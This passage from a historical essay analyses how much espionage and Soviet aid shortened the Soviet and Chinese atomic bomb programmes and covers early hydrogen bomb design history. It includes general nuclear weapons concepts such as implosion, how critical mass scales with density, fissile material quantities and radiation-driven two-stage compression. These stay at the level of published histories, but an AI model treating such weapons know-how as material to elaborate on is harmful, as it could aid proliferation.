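| Forecaster | Forecast made | First Soviet bomb expected | Compared with August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 | About 2 years late |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
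| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | About the end of 1947 | Nearly 2 years early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | About 2 years late |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Up to 4 years late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | Probably 4 years late |

If spies accounted for the whole difference, they saved as much as 16 years by Groves's forecast, while by Vandenberg's they held the Soviets up by nearly two. The subtraction actually gives a sum of two things:

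forecast date − test date = years the spies saved + the forecaster's other errors

Groves credited Fuchs with saving the Soviets one year, which leaves at least ten years of Groves's error unexplained. Gordin thinks Groves understood the obstacles well, including the ruined economy and the lack of uranium, but didn't reckon with Stalin, who could put aside the needs of an impoverished population, send prospectors all over Central Asia and take chemical plants from Eastern Europe. Groves had come closer in September 1945, when he told the War Department that the science would take three years and the industry five "by major effort". If the Soviets worked on both at once, that meant a bomb in 1950. He got his much later dates by assuming an ordinary effort, or one in complete secrecy.

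A forecast can be nearly right for reasons that have nothing to do with spies. Bethe and Seitz's forecast date, 1951, happens to match Holloway's date for a Soviet bomb without intelligence, but their method was too rough for the forecast to count as a measurement. They arrived at five years by weighing incentives, talent, industry and uranium for a list of countries that included Sweden and Argentina, and an error of two years for any country would have been unremarkable. Many forecasters also kept saying "five years" as the years passed, and they meant different things by having a bomb. Some meant understanding the physics, and others meant a test or a stockpile.

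The CIA's forecasts got worse over time. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues discuss several explanations in *Book Review Roundtable*, including a belief that Soviet science was backward, the exclusion of scientists from intelligence work after the war, and the difficulty of gathering intelligence inside Stalin's Soviet Union. They cite a CIA estimate from July 1949 that ruled out a Soviet bomb before mid-1951.

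One of the agency's calculations was much more accurate than its forecasts. In June 1947 its analysts assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviets had just reached the stage the Americans reached in December 1942, when the first experimental reactor started in Chicago. They added the time the Americans had then taken to build a bomb and got January 1950. Kurchatov's experimental reactor had actually started in December 1946, about six months earlier than they assumed. Adding the same amount of time to that date gives July 1949, and the Soviets tested their bomb at the end of August.

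### Uranium from a tannery

The analysts had rejected their worst case because they thought, with good reason, that the Soviets had too little uranium. An Anglo-American buying agency that Groves had helped to set up controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it in the Belgian Congo. The best ore available to the United States was more than half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2%. The Soviets therefore had to dig and process far more rock for each ton of metal.

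Soviet scientists had looked for better uranium deposits for decades. They had 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940, according to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021), and a large search in 1943 and 1944 found no new deposits. The NKVD took over the mines in 1944 and put prisoners to work in them. In the spring of 1945 it counted 430 tons of available ore, which at 1 or 2% uranium would have contained only 4 to 9 tons of the metal. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) notes that Kurchatov reported a stock of 7 tons of uranium oxide in May, which fits this estimate. His experimental reactor would need 46 tons of uranium, and the first production reactor another 150.

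That month Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went looking for uranium in Germany. They searched Berlin more or less at random until a bookkeeper at a former paint factory directed them to a building where someone had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of it, but not where. Soviet counterintelligence then interrogated a Rohes manager until he named a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone, and the two physicists visited nine before they found the right one. The uranium was in barrels in a tannery's warehouse.

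The tannery held more than 100 tons of oxide, and another Soviet team found nearly 100 tons at a bombed factory north of Berlin. Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the searchers had brought back a total of 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. That would have contained roughly 250 tons of uranium, more than enough for the first loads of both reactors.

Kurchatov thought the uranium captured in Germany had saved the project a year. Oleynikov suggests that it may even have made the programme possible, which seems too strong, because the Soviets soon had substantial mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany as well. A year is a reasonable guess at how long they would otherwise have waited for the mines to produce enough uranium. But they gained that year because the Red Army occupied eastern Germany, so it shouldn't count towards the years that spies in America saved.

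American analysts could have learned how much uranium the Soviets were processing from the calcium that the Bitterfeld works was sending east. They calculated from it that Soviet plants could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, enough to fill the Soviet production reactor in under three months. Steury says they set this aside because pre-war geological surveys seemed to rule it out. Yet the surveys didn't justify the later dates they gave for the first Soviet bomb, because in 1947 the analysts credited the Soviets with 514 tons of oxide already in hand, enough to fill that reactor nearly three times. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a later CIA estimate reproduced by Atomic Archive, said that earlier figures for Soviet uranium had been too low. It raised the number of bombs that the Soviets might have by 1955 but left the probable date of the first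 one at mid-1953.

Even with the German uranium, plutonium came late. The production reactor started in June 1948, and the test 14 months later used 6.5 kilograms of plutonium, according to Khariton. Chemists had to extract that small amount from a large mass of irradiated uranium in a separate plant.

### When a stolen design saves time

A comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests that reactors and plutonium determined how quickly the Soviets could build a bomb. The Americans took 31 months from their first reactor to their first test, and they had to develop a workable implosion bomb in that time. The Soviets took 32 months, although they had a description of an implosion bomb before their first reactor started. Peierls, in a 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books, notes that both programmes took about four years from the start of the serious effort to the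 test. According to Gordin, no country since has been faster than the Manhattan Project, although every later programme began with the knowledge that a bomb was possible.

Two similar totals don't prove that the stolen design was useless. The Soviet Union was poorer than the United States, much of it was in ruins, and it had worse ore. It might have taken five or six years without help. But a design can shorten a programme only if the design work would otherwise have finished last. Let P be the number of years until enough plutonium is ready. Let D₀ be the time needed to produce a working design without the spies, and D₁ the time needed with their help. If the two tasks run side by side:

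years saved = max(P, D₀) − max(P, D₁)

Suppose producing the plutonium takes four years and the designers need three years with the stolen design. The time saved then depends on how long they would have needed without it.

| Design time without spies | Design work avoided | Test without spies | Test with spies | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1 year | After 4 years | After 4 years | 0 |
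| 5 years | 2 years | After 5 years | After 4 years | 1 |
| 7 years | 4 years | After 7 years | After 4 years | 3 |

In every row, one year of the design work avoided is wasted, because the finished design has to wait for plutonium.

The Soviet designers had less slack than this. They missed their first deadline even with the American design, and the new deadline, March 1949, was only five months before the test. If they had needed much longer, the test would probably have been delayed. This is the best reason to think that the spies saved some time, despite Wellerstein's point that most of the work is in producing the fissile material.

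How much time espionage saved depends on when Khariton's group would have arrived at implosion by themselves. Without Fuchs's warning about plutonium-240, they would probably have discovered the problem in 1947, when the experimental reactor could supply some plutonium to measure. The Americans went from that discovery to a test in about a year, but they had an exceptional group of experts who had already begun to study implosion. At the same speed, the Soviets would have had a design in 1948, before they had the plutonium to use in it, and the stolen papers would have saved no time. If they had needed four years, they would have tested in 1951, two years later than they did.

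Without espionage, the Soviets would more likely have needed four years than one to design the bomb. Their designers took about three years from the opening of their laboratory at Sarov to turn a detailed description into a bomb, and inventing one would probably have taken at least as long. A saving of one to two years on the design therefore seems most defensible. Khariton's figure of three years implies that the Soviets would have needed about five years after 1947 to develop implosion themselves, which is possible.

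### The choice of plutonium

This calculation treats the date when plutonium became available as fixed, but intelligence affected that date too. Kurchatov took up the plutonium route in 1943 partly because the spies' reports had drawn his attention to it. If he had put his main effort into uranium-235 instead, designing the bomb might have taken two years, since a gun-type bomb is easy to design, and producing the enriched uranium might have taken six, since the Soviet plants produced none until 1951. The test needed both, so it would have come after six years rather than four. The spies would then have saved two years by pointing to plutonium, even if Soviet physicists could easily have designed an implosion bomb themselves. Six years may be too few, because those plants used the diffusion process, which Kurchatov had added to his programme after reading the intelligence.

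Kurchatov probably would not have kept to uranium for long, though. The Smyth Report revealed in August 1945 that the Americans had made plutonium in reactors, and the Soviet crash programme started that month. Without spies, he could have changed course before spending much money on the wrong plants. But he would have lacked the two and a half years of planning for a graphite reactor that his small laboratory had actually done by then, mostly while it had almost no uranium to put in one.

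That planning still helped. Kurchatov had the experimental reactor running 16 months after Hiroshima. He also began preparing the production reactor before the experimental one had started, which was less risky because he knew from two sources that the American reactors had worked. If he had started from the Smyth Report alone, the plutonium might have come some months later, perhaps as much as a year.

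Such a delay in getting plutonium would have overlapped with the delay in the design. If the design would not have been ready until 1951 anyway, getting the plutonium in 1950 instead of 1949 would not have delayed the test. So the choice of route doesn't add another year to the one or two that the design saved. It matters more if Soviet physicists would have invented implosion quickly, because the test would then have had to wait for the plutonium.

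### Checking and deriving

In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin considers it an open question whether espionage saved the Soviet Union any time overall, because Soviet scientists spent time checking, rechecking and adapting the stolen data. Khariton's account lends him some support. "We had sketches, but we did not have all the calculations," he told Higgins, and his group had to "repeat all the work done by the Americans" in case the sketches were disinformation.

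Checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to arrange the explosives, only one works, and testing each takes two months. Scientists who already have the right arrangement need two months to confirm it, while scientists who test the arrangements one at a time in random order need 11 months on average to find it. Khariton's team could therefore repeat every American calculation behind the final design and still avoid most of the American search. Some of the checking also taught them skills they would have needed for any bomb.

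So checking the stolen design probably took less time than the design saved. Gordin could still be right that the spies saved no time, but for a different reason, which is that the plutonium would have been the last part ready even without the stolen design.

He does grant that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty". In the same example, the search takes 11 months on average but 20 with bad luck, while the check always takes two, so a programme with a stolen design avoids the risk of a long delay as well as the average one. Avoiding that risk mattered more because the Soviets had so little plutonium. If Khariton was right about the shortage, his group might have waited many months after a failed test for enough to try again.

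## The Chinese atomic bomb and how independent it was

Chinese leaders decided to build an atomic bomb on 15 January 1955, and Chinese scientists tested one on 16 October 1964. In between, the Soviet Union supplied China with much of a nuclear industry and engineers to explain it, but never the full design of a bomb. Kurchatov, by contrast, had received a detailed American design from spies, but the Soviet Union had to build its own plants.

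At the January meeting Mao Zedong told the Communist Party's secretariat that China would succeed with Soviet help, and could "also achieve success even if we do it ourselves". *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), which traces the Soviet aid through Chinese and Russian archives, quotes this from Chinese records. Mao had little basis for his confidence. Two weeks later Zhou Enlai, the premier, admitted to the government that he and his colleagues had at first recognised only the terms in documents on atomic energy. Zhou asked a fellow minister, Yang Xiufeng, whether he understood the subject. Yang said no, and Zhou told him to sit in on some courses.

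China had a few good physicists and an institute for them to work in. The thesis *China's Bomb* traces the programme's origins to 1945, four years before the Communists took power, and argues that it did not start from nothing in 1955.

### Reactors, prospecting and training, 1954–57

In October 1954, Mao asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev was taken aback and advised him to spend the money on the economy and rely on Soviet bombs for protection, but he offered a small research reactor. Shen and Xia think he offered the reactor only because he was fighting rivals at home and wanted Mao's support.

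Kurchatov and the Soviet minister in charge of the nuclear industry had already proposed such an offer in April 1954, in a letter that *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (Ichikawa, 2019) discusses. They wanted to give China a reactor for learning, particle accelerators, seven tons of heavy water and a few tons of uranium, to counter American nuclear aid to Western Europe. They also admired several Chinese physicists who had studied in the West. They told their government that the most powerful of this equipment could make at most five grams of plutonium a day. At that rate, China would have needed to run it continuously for about three and a half years to make the 6.5 kilograms in the first Soviet bomb.

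The aid came in stages during 1955 and 1956. Under an agreement of January 1955, Soviet geologists joined Chinese teams to look for uranium. Another agreement in April provided for a heavy-water reactor and a cyclotron near Beijing, and both were working by mid-1958. In March 1956 eleven socialist countries founded a joint research institute at Dubna, outside Moscow, and China paid a fifth of the costs. Many leading Chinese physicists worked there, and one of them, Wang Ganchang, became its vice director.

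In May 1957 Evgeny Vorobyev, a close colleague of Kurchatov, arrived in Beijing with about a dozen specialists. They wrote courses on enriched uranium and plutonium and supervised experiments. By the time he left in November 1959, according to Shen and Xia, the Chinese institute had grown from about 60 nuclear physicists to 6,000. The larger number presumably includes many technicians and new graduates, but people were still arriving quickly. In April 1956 the party had ordered other departments to transfer 1,895 officials and engineers and 5,055 workers to atomic energy, and had assigned it more than 3,000 new graduates.

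None of this was officially for weapons, though Mao always intended to use it for them. The documents the Soviets handed over in these years never discussed weapons. When Chinese officials said openly that they wanted to learn how to make material for a bomb, the Soviets didn't reply.

### A bomb promised and withheld

Soviet policy changed in 1957, when Khrushchev's rivals nearly removed him and Mao promptly backed him. On 15 October the two governments signed an agreement on "new technology for national defence". The Soviet Union agreed to supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints, sell China equipment for enriching uranium, and provide the first uranium for the enrichment plant to process. It would also help design a test site and train people to run a test. A further agreement in September 1958 scheduled the individual projects for completion in 1959 or 1960.

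In the summer of 1958, weapons specialists came to China from Khariton's design centre at Sarov. One covered the general physics, including critical mass. Evgeny Negin lectured on the explosive charge, and a third man drew the charge inside its casing and explained the automatic devices around it. Before they left, an official in Moscow had told them that the Chinese wanted to make a bomb and "we should tell them how to do it". But each man could speak only about his own part of a 1951 design, and Soviet leaders refused to let them describe anything newer. Khariton's designers had tested their first improvement on the American bomb in 1951, so the Chinese were learning about a design derived from the one Fuchs had given away.

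Other advisers had vaguer orders. A 1957 report to the Soviet leadership noted that some teachers, afraid of being punished for revealing secrets, kept silent or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers.

Relations between China and the Soviet Union worsened from August 1958, when China shelled an island held by Taiwan's Nationalist government without consulting the Soviets. Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. During the fighting, China recovered an unexploded American air-to-air missile. China was slow to share it, and when the Soviets received it, the heat sensor that guided the missile was missing.

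The teaching model was ready by then. Soviet officials asked the Chinese to build a secure storeroom for it, then complained that the storeroom wasn't secure enough. The Chinese improved it and the inspectors approved. Meanwhile, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year, and nobody in Moscow would say whether to send them.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leaders approved a letter suspending delivery for two years. They said that news of the gift might wreck their talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. They also made a critical-path argument that China would lose nothing by waiting, because it needed at least two more years to produce fissile material and would have no use for the design data before then. This argument was convenient for a government that wanted to break a promise.

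Chinese leaders named the bomb project 596, after the letter of June 1959. According to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*, planners had already been developing a parallel programme in case Soviet aid stopped. In July 1959 Zhou Enlai passed on the party's decision to start "from the very beginning" and build a bomb within eight years.

The Soviet advisers left a year later. On 8 July 1960 the five men in charge of installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant went home, and by 23 August the last specialist in the nuclear industry had gone. The advisers took important blueprints with them, though some quietly left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

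### What had arrived by August 1960

The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 nuclear industrial projects. By September 1960, nine were complete, and nine others had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. This count is of little help in understanding the bomb, because the unfinished projects mattered much more in some places than in others.

| Part of the programme | What had arrived | What had not |
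|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore and processing | Geologists, prospecting and mining equipment, training | The promised uranium hexafluoride, the gas that an enrichment plant works on; much of the technology for making reactor fuel |
| Lanzhou enrichment plant | A nearly finished plant with most of its machines | Soviet staff to finish installing and starting it; the technology of the diffusion barriers |
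| Plutonium | A research reactor and experience of extracting small amounts | The production reactor, beyond its foundations; a settled process for extracting the plutonium |
| Warhead design | Lectures in 1958 and a few figures given orally | The teaching model, its blueprints and the technical documents |
| Test site | Advice on building the site | Soviet specialists to help with the test |

Historians disagree most about the diffusion plant at Lanzhou. In 2009 Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng of China's National University of Defense Technology published a study of the technology transfer, which Shen and Xia quote at length. The study lists the plant and its barriers among the advanced technologies that the Soviet Union did not transfer. But the official Chinese history of 1987 describes the plant as basically complete when the Soviets withdrew, with a fairly full set of equipment. An American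 government agency translated parts of that history as *Selections From 'China Today'* (Foreign Broadcast Information Service, 1988).

Both descriptions can be right. The Soviets delivered machines but did not share how to make the porous barriers inside them, so China could run one plant but would have struggled to build a second. The official history has little on where the machines came from. Ichikawa compared its photograph of one with a Soviet diffusion machine and found them alike, which supports Negin's later account that the Soviet Union had supplied diffusion equipment. The Soviets had also sent a separator with 250 tons of electromagnets, which engineers took out of Kurchatov's institute in Moscow.

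Estimates of how many Soviet specialists took part also vary. A former Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000 under his ministry, while a Russian source gives 640. With either number, the advisers must have passed on a great deal of tacit knowledge to Chinese staff as they helped install equipment and train operators in plants and laboratories, even if no one recorded it.

### Why the first bomb used uranium

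China had begun two production lines for fissile material, one for enriched uranium and one for plutonium. When Soviet help stopped, the uranium plant at Lanzhou was nearly finished, but the plutonium reactor was only a pit with a concrete slab in it. The ministry responsible for the nuclear industry concentrated its people and materials on Lanzhou and stopped work on the reactor.

Kurchatov had started with the easier route, but Chinese engineers could start with the harder one, gaseous diffusion, because Soviet engineers had already spent years making the machines work. Spies could not have provided this help. A stolen description of the process would have left the Chinese to build thousands of machines with hardly any of the necessary industry.

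The Chinese still had to make uranium hexafluoride, a radioactive and highly corrosive gas. The Soviet Union had promised enough of it to start the plant. The ministry had two institutes make the gas with simple, small-scale equipment while construction of a proper conversion plant continued, an approach people at the time called "riding a donkey in search of a horse". The workshop for uranium dioxide took three months to design, build and equip, and the next, for uranium tetrafluoride, took two. Trial production of hexafluoride, the last step, began in December 1960, about four months after the final Soviet adviser left.

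Starting Lanzhou took much longer. The plant had several thousand main machines joined by kilometres of pipe, and workers had to clean and treat the insides so that the system would hold a vacuum. Nobody there had run such a plant. The staff wrote their own operating procedures, rehearsed accidents and began treating the pipes in December 1961. They obtained uranium rich enough for a bomb on 14 January 1964, three and a half years after the Soviet installers left.

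With uranium, the Chinese could have built a simple gun-type bomb. They built an implosion bomb instead, which is harder to design but needs less fuel, because squeezing a lump of metal brings its nuclei closer together and lets a smaller lump sustain the reaction. For a bare sphere the critical mass falls with the square of the density:

critical mass ∝ 1 / density²

Squeezing uranium to twice its normal density cuts the critical mass to a quarter. The encyclopedia entry *Project 596* says the 1964 bomb contained about 15 kilograms of uranium. Needing less uranium helped China, whose only enrichment plant had just begun to work.

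### The nine calculations

The Beijing institute that designed the bomb, usually called the Ninth Institute, had opened in 1958 to receive and study the Soviet model and data. According to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024), the institute began exploring bomb design on its own in early 1960, after the Soviet refusal. Deng Jiaxian, who had earned a doctorate in the United States, and a group of new graduates did the theoretical work.

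A Soviet adviser had once described a bomb to the ministry's leaders, giving a few figures aloud. According to Wu, Wang and He (2025), in *Zhou Guangzhao and China's endeavor for nuclear weapons science and technology*, these figures supplied only the boundary conditions, meaning roughly where the problem starts and ends. The Chinese researchers had to find the equations, the properties of the materials and a method of calculation for themselves. Their superiors told them to work through the Soviet example first, since answers that matched the adviser's would show that their method was sound.

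The first calculation began in April 1960 and took a month, and one number differed greatly from the Soviet figure. *Deng Jiaxian*, another encyclopedia entry, identifies the quantity as the pressure needed at the centre of the bomb. The team suspected that its calculation steps were too coarse, so it refined them and calculated again, but the result still disagreed. New staff arrived from other institutes and tried other approaches. After nine complete calculations, the Chinese results agreed with one another but not with the adviser's figure, and the group was arguing fiercely about which to believe. Peng Huanwu, the physicist who supervised them, would not let the matter drop just because their own answers matched.

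Zhou Guangzhao, a theorist who had recently returned from Dubna, joined in May 1961. He checked all nine calculations with a hand-cranked calculator and found no errors. He then calculated the maximum work the explosives could do. The Soviet figure would have required more than that, so it could not be right. This ended an argument that had lasted more than nine months.

Khariton's team had been able to compare two spies' reports of a design that had already worked, while the Chinese had only a single number, given to them orally. A second source could have exposed the error quickly. Wu and colleagues don't explain how the mistake arose, and a slip of memory or an error in the notes would account for it as well as deliberate deception would.

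The long argument had some value because it gave inexperienced people a method they could defend. Wu and colleagues work at the Ninth Institute's successor and treat the episode as a founding legend, so they have a strong reason to make the Soviet briefing sound meagre. Russian veterans remembered telling the Chinese nearly everything they could within their limits. These accounts are more compatible than they seem. A lecturer can describe an implosion bomb's explosive shell, detonators and core fairly fully, which saves his listeners from having to discover implosion themselves but still leaves them unable to calculate whether a bomb will go off.

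The group experimented at a firing range borrowed from army engineers and by the end of 1962 had learned how to produce an implosion. Deng submitted the theoretical design in March 1963. On 20 November the designers exploded a complete device without its uranium core, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018). Shortly before the real test, Zhou Enlai asked how likely the bomb was to go off too early, and Zhou Guangzhao's group rechecked the odds and assured him they were very small. The bomb exploded with the force of about 22,000 tons of TNT, the same as the first Soviet bomb.

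### Training abroad and published sources

Western universities trained much of China's scientific talent. Deng received his doctorate from Purdue University in 1950 and sailed for China nine days later, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China's 'father of 2 bombs' only emerged from the shadows*. Peng had studied under Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. Qian Sanqiang, who headed the main nuclear institute, had spent more than a decade in Paris with Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie. In 1951, Irène Joliot-Curie also gave a Chinese chemist radium to take home for nuclear research.

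These people had learned physics in the West, but not how to build bombs. Neither Deng nor Zhou Guangzhao knew the theory of detonation or shock waves when the design work began, and they studied it in weekly classes alongside their juniors. Zhou later said that China moved quickly partly because it transferred scientists with a record in basic research to the programme, which he considered one of the main reasons. His own career supports this. He had made his name in particle physics at Dubna, and in 1960, when they heard that the Soviet Union was withdrawing its experts, he and several colleagues there wrote home to volunteer for weapons work. The Chinese programme thus got some of its best people from the joint institute just as the Soviet government was trying to hold the programme back.

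Publications helped less with designing the bomb than with choosing which plants to build. The Smyth Report was no help with implosion, and specialised papers were scarce. In 1963 Zhou needed a better description of how matter behaves under extreme pressure, but he found only scattered Soviet articles and spent several months deriving one himself.

### The claim about Klaus Fuchs

Britain released Klaus Fuchs from prison in 1959, and he moved to East Germany. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History states as fact that Qian Sanqiang travelled there that July and spent the summer discussing the Nagasaki bomb with him in detail. If this is true, Fuchs gave the same American design to both the Soviet Union and China.

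The claim comes from *The Nuclear Express* (2009), a book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, which the museum lists among its sources. Stillman, who worked at Los Alamos, questioned Chinese scientists who visited the United States and later toured Chinese nuclear sites. Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* reports that he believed the best intelligence often came from directly questioning a well-informed visitor. Even good intelligence of this kind needs support from a document or a second witness, and the museum cites neither for this claim. The museum also suggests, from the same book, that the programme may have benefited from Joan Hinton, a Los Alamos physicist who moved to China in 1948, but gives no example of nuclear work she did there.

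The nine calculations are evidence against the Fuchs story. Qian was a deputy minister in the ministry that had ordered them. If he had spent a summer studying a proven implosion bomb, he could have given Deng's group something better than a single doubtful number, and the group might have settled its argument much sooner. He could have kept quiet to protect his source, as Kurchatov did, but Kurchatov still steered his physicists towards the right answers. The silence of official Chinese writers about Fuchs is only weak evidence against the story, because they would have good reason to leave him out of an account of self-reliance.

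The claim is possible but unproven. Even if the meeting took place, it probably didn't matter much, because Fuchs would have been recalling mid-1940s work on a plutonium bomb, and Soviet specialists had lectured in Beijing on a later design the year before.

### Competing accounts of independence

The official history presents the bomb as a triumph of self-reliance after the Soviet Union broke its agreements. Its account of the years after 1960 is detailed and mostly convincing, but it discloses less about the 1950s. Ichikawa argues that Kurchatov's letters and the memories of Soviet engineers are evidence against the whole account of self-reliance. The letters show only what Soviet planners wanted to send, so the machines that were delivered are better evidence.

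Khrushchev exaggerated in the other direction. On 3 October 1964, two weeks before the test, he told Japanese visitors that the Chinese could explode a bomb because the Soviet Union had given them the equipment, taught them how and kept no secrets from them. The wagons that never left the Soviet Union disprove his last claim.

In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), the pioneering engineering history in English, John Lewis and Xue Litai attributed the Soviet pledge of full-scale help in the winter of 1955–56 to a need for Chinese uranium. Shen and Xia reject this because the Soviet government itself proposed in July 1956 to give up its share in the mines and leave them to Chinese management, which would have been odd if it were desperate for the ore. They think Khrushchev made the weapons agreement in return for political support, and Liu and Liu likewise call it "an unwilling concession". That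 explanation fits the timing better, though one of Kurchatov's letters mentions the allies' uranium as a reason to help them.

Shen and Xia make the strongest claim for the aid, concluding that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements it signed with the Soviet Union, and that no other country would have given it such help. Liu and Liu emphasise the gaps in the aid, above all the design and production problems that China had to solve alone in making reactor fuel. These conclusions answer different questions and both are sound, since a country can depend on a foreign plant and still have to work out for itself how to run it.

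The newest history, Zhang (2025), *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, draws on Chinese sources that earlier historians had not used. Zhang is a nuclear physicist who trained in Beijing and is now at Harvard. Zhao (2026), reviewing the book in *The Bomb is Back*, notes that it covers individual scientists and officials as well as the hardware, and highlights the strengths of the experts who had been overseas. On this view, much of China's independence lay in its people, some of whom had trained in Indiana, Paris or Dubna.

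China therefore handled the theoretical design, the explosives experiments, the production of uranium hexafluoride and the first operation of the Lanzhou enrichment plant independently. It relied on Soviet help for prospecting, the research reactor, the plan for the nuclear industry and the enrichment machines. The basic concept of the bomb was only partly independent, because Chinese scientists designed their own implosion bomb but knew from Soviet lectures to pursue implosion.

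### The years gained and lost

Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of how much time Soviet aid saved. Soviet leaders and scientists repeatedly claimed that it saved at least 15 years, which would put an unaided Chinese test in 1979 or later. *China's Nuclear Programme* reports this figure and rejects it. The people who gave the figure were claiming credit, and no reconstruction supports it.

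The plutonium line offers a rough comparison, because China had to build most of it without Soviet help. China produced its first weapons-grade plutonium in September 1968, more than four and a half years after Lanzhou produced enriched uranium. If the Soviets had left Lanzhou as unfinished as the reactor, China might have waited about that much longer for its first fissile material. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of Soviet help, since the ministry had deliberately stopped work on the reactor and the Cultural Revolution disrupted the country from 1966. But the reactor's builders had received years of Soviet teaching, which a wholly unaided programme would have lacked. Soviet help seems likely to have saved China several years, though 15 seems too many.

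How long the withdrawal delayed the bomb is just as uncertain. Shen and Xia write that it may have delayed the test but don't say by how much. One starting point is the Soviet letter of June 1959, in which the Soviets estimated that China would have fissile material in two years at the earliest, or mid-1961. It came about two and a half years after that. But two years was a minimum, and Soviet policy was not the only cause of delay. Mao's Great Leap Forward, the forced industrial and farming campaign that began in 1958, caused a famine that killed tens of millions and severely slowed work at the weapons base. In 1961 some officials wanted to suspend the bomb programme.

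Suppose, though, that continued Soviet help would have brought the uranium by mid-1961. The test would still have had to wait for the design.

| Soviet help after June 1959 | Uranium ready | Design ready | Both ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as happened | January 1964 | November 1963 | January 1964 |
| Teaching model only | January 1964 | Before November 1963 | January 1964 |
| Help at Lanzhou only | Mid-1961 | November 1963 | November 1963 |
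| Both | Mid-1961 | Before November 1963 | Before November 1963 |

Going by these dates, the missing model, which Chinese leaders resented enough to name the project after, did not delay the test by itself. Help at Lanzhou alone would have saved no more than about two months, because the uranium would have been ready before the design. China could have tested a year or more earlier only with both. The table probably understates how much time help at Lanzhou would have saved, since designers who expected uranium in 1961 would have hurried, and the party could have sent them more people.

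## The hydrogen bomb in the Soviet Union, China and France

The hydrogen bomb is a better test than the atomic bomb of what a demonstration can do by itself. Soviet leaders had spies' reports on the atomic bomb before Hiroshima, and China had industrial plants and lecturers from the Soviet Union. But nobody has shown that either country had a working hydrogen bomb design before it made its own. Both knew such a bomb existed. Because they already made atomic bombs, they had most of the industry they needed and mainly lacked the idea behind a working design.

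### Why the two-stage idea was not obvious

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join. The usual fuels are deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Fusion fuel has no critical mass to limit how much can be used, so in principle the explosion can be as large as the designer likes. But fusion requires very high temperatures, and from 1942 Edward Teller planned to reach them with an atomic bomb.

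In Teller's first scheme, the "Super", an atomic bomb would heat part of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, and the burning would spread through the rest. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) describe in *The H-Bomb* how this plan failed in 1950. Their main source is a secret history written for the US government in 1952 by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant found that lighting the fuel would take huge amounts of tritium, and a reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead. Ulam and the physicist Enrico Fermi then found that the fuel would probably go out even if lit, because it would lose heat faster than fusion produced it.

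In early 1951 Ulam suggested using one atomic bomb to compress a separate second device. Teller proposed using the first bomb's radiation, rather than its shock wave, to compress it. Compressed fuel loses its energy more slowly, so it can keep burning. The United States tested this two-stage design in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, in a test called Mike. The explosion was equivalent to more than 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), roughly 500 times the Nagasaki bomb. The device weighed about 80 tons, too much for any aircraft to carry.

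Designers had missed the idea for years because they were trying to make the fuel hotter rather than denser. Teller may have realised by 1946 that compression would help, but he was thinking of chemical explosives, which are far too weak. Bethe thought the solution "came about by a series of accidents". For example, the planners of an earlier test had happened to choose, from three possible mechanisms, the one that carried energy by radiation. Ulam's suggestion came at the right moment, and Teller combined it with that mechanism. Bethe wrote that any careful programme would have done calculations that persuaded nearly every scientist to give up, and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had followed a similar course.

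Bethe had a reason to stress luck, since he was arguing that spies could not have given the Soviets a usable bomb. Other countries later arrived at the same design, so either it was easier to find than he thought or they had help.

### What Fuchs had passed on

Fuchs attended a conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946, and by 1948 he had given Soviet agents a detailed account of the American work. He was arrested in February 1950, 13 months before Teller and Ulam wrote up the design that worked. Bethe told the US government that if the Soviets had followed Fuchs's information, "we can only be happy", because they would have wasted a lot of effort.

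Soviet theorists did waste some effort on the Tube, their own version of the Super. They worked on it until the end of 1953, according to *The Race Accelerates* by German Goncharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet two-stage bomb and later wrote a history of the programme.

Teller disagreed with Bethe about Fuchs, and he was partly right. In 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had designed an igniter for the Super that used radiation for compression, and Fuchs gave the design to the Soviets too. Soviet designers decided that a shock could do the same job more simply, so they kept Fuchs's version as a backup and never analysed it. From 1948 they therefore had part of the answer, the use of radiation for compression, but it belonged to a scheme that didn't work, and they had no way to tell that it was the valuable part. The Americans had the same design and took nearly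 five years to get from it to a working one.

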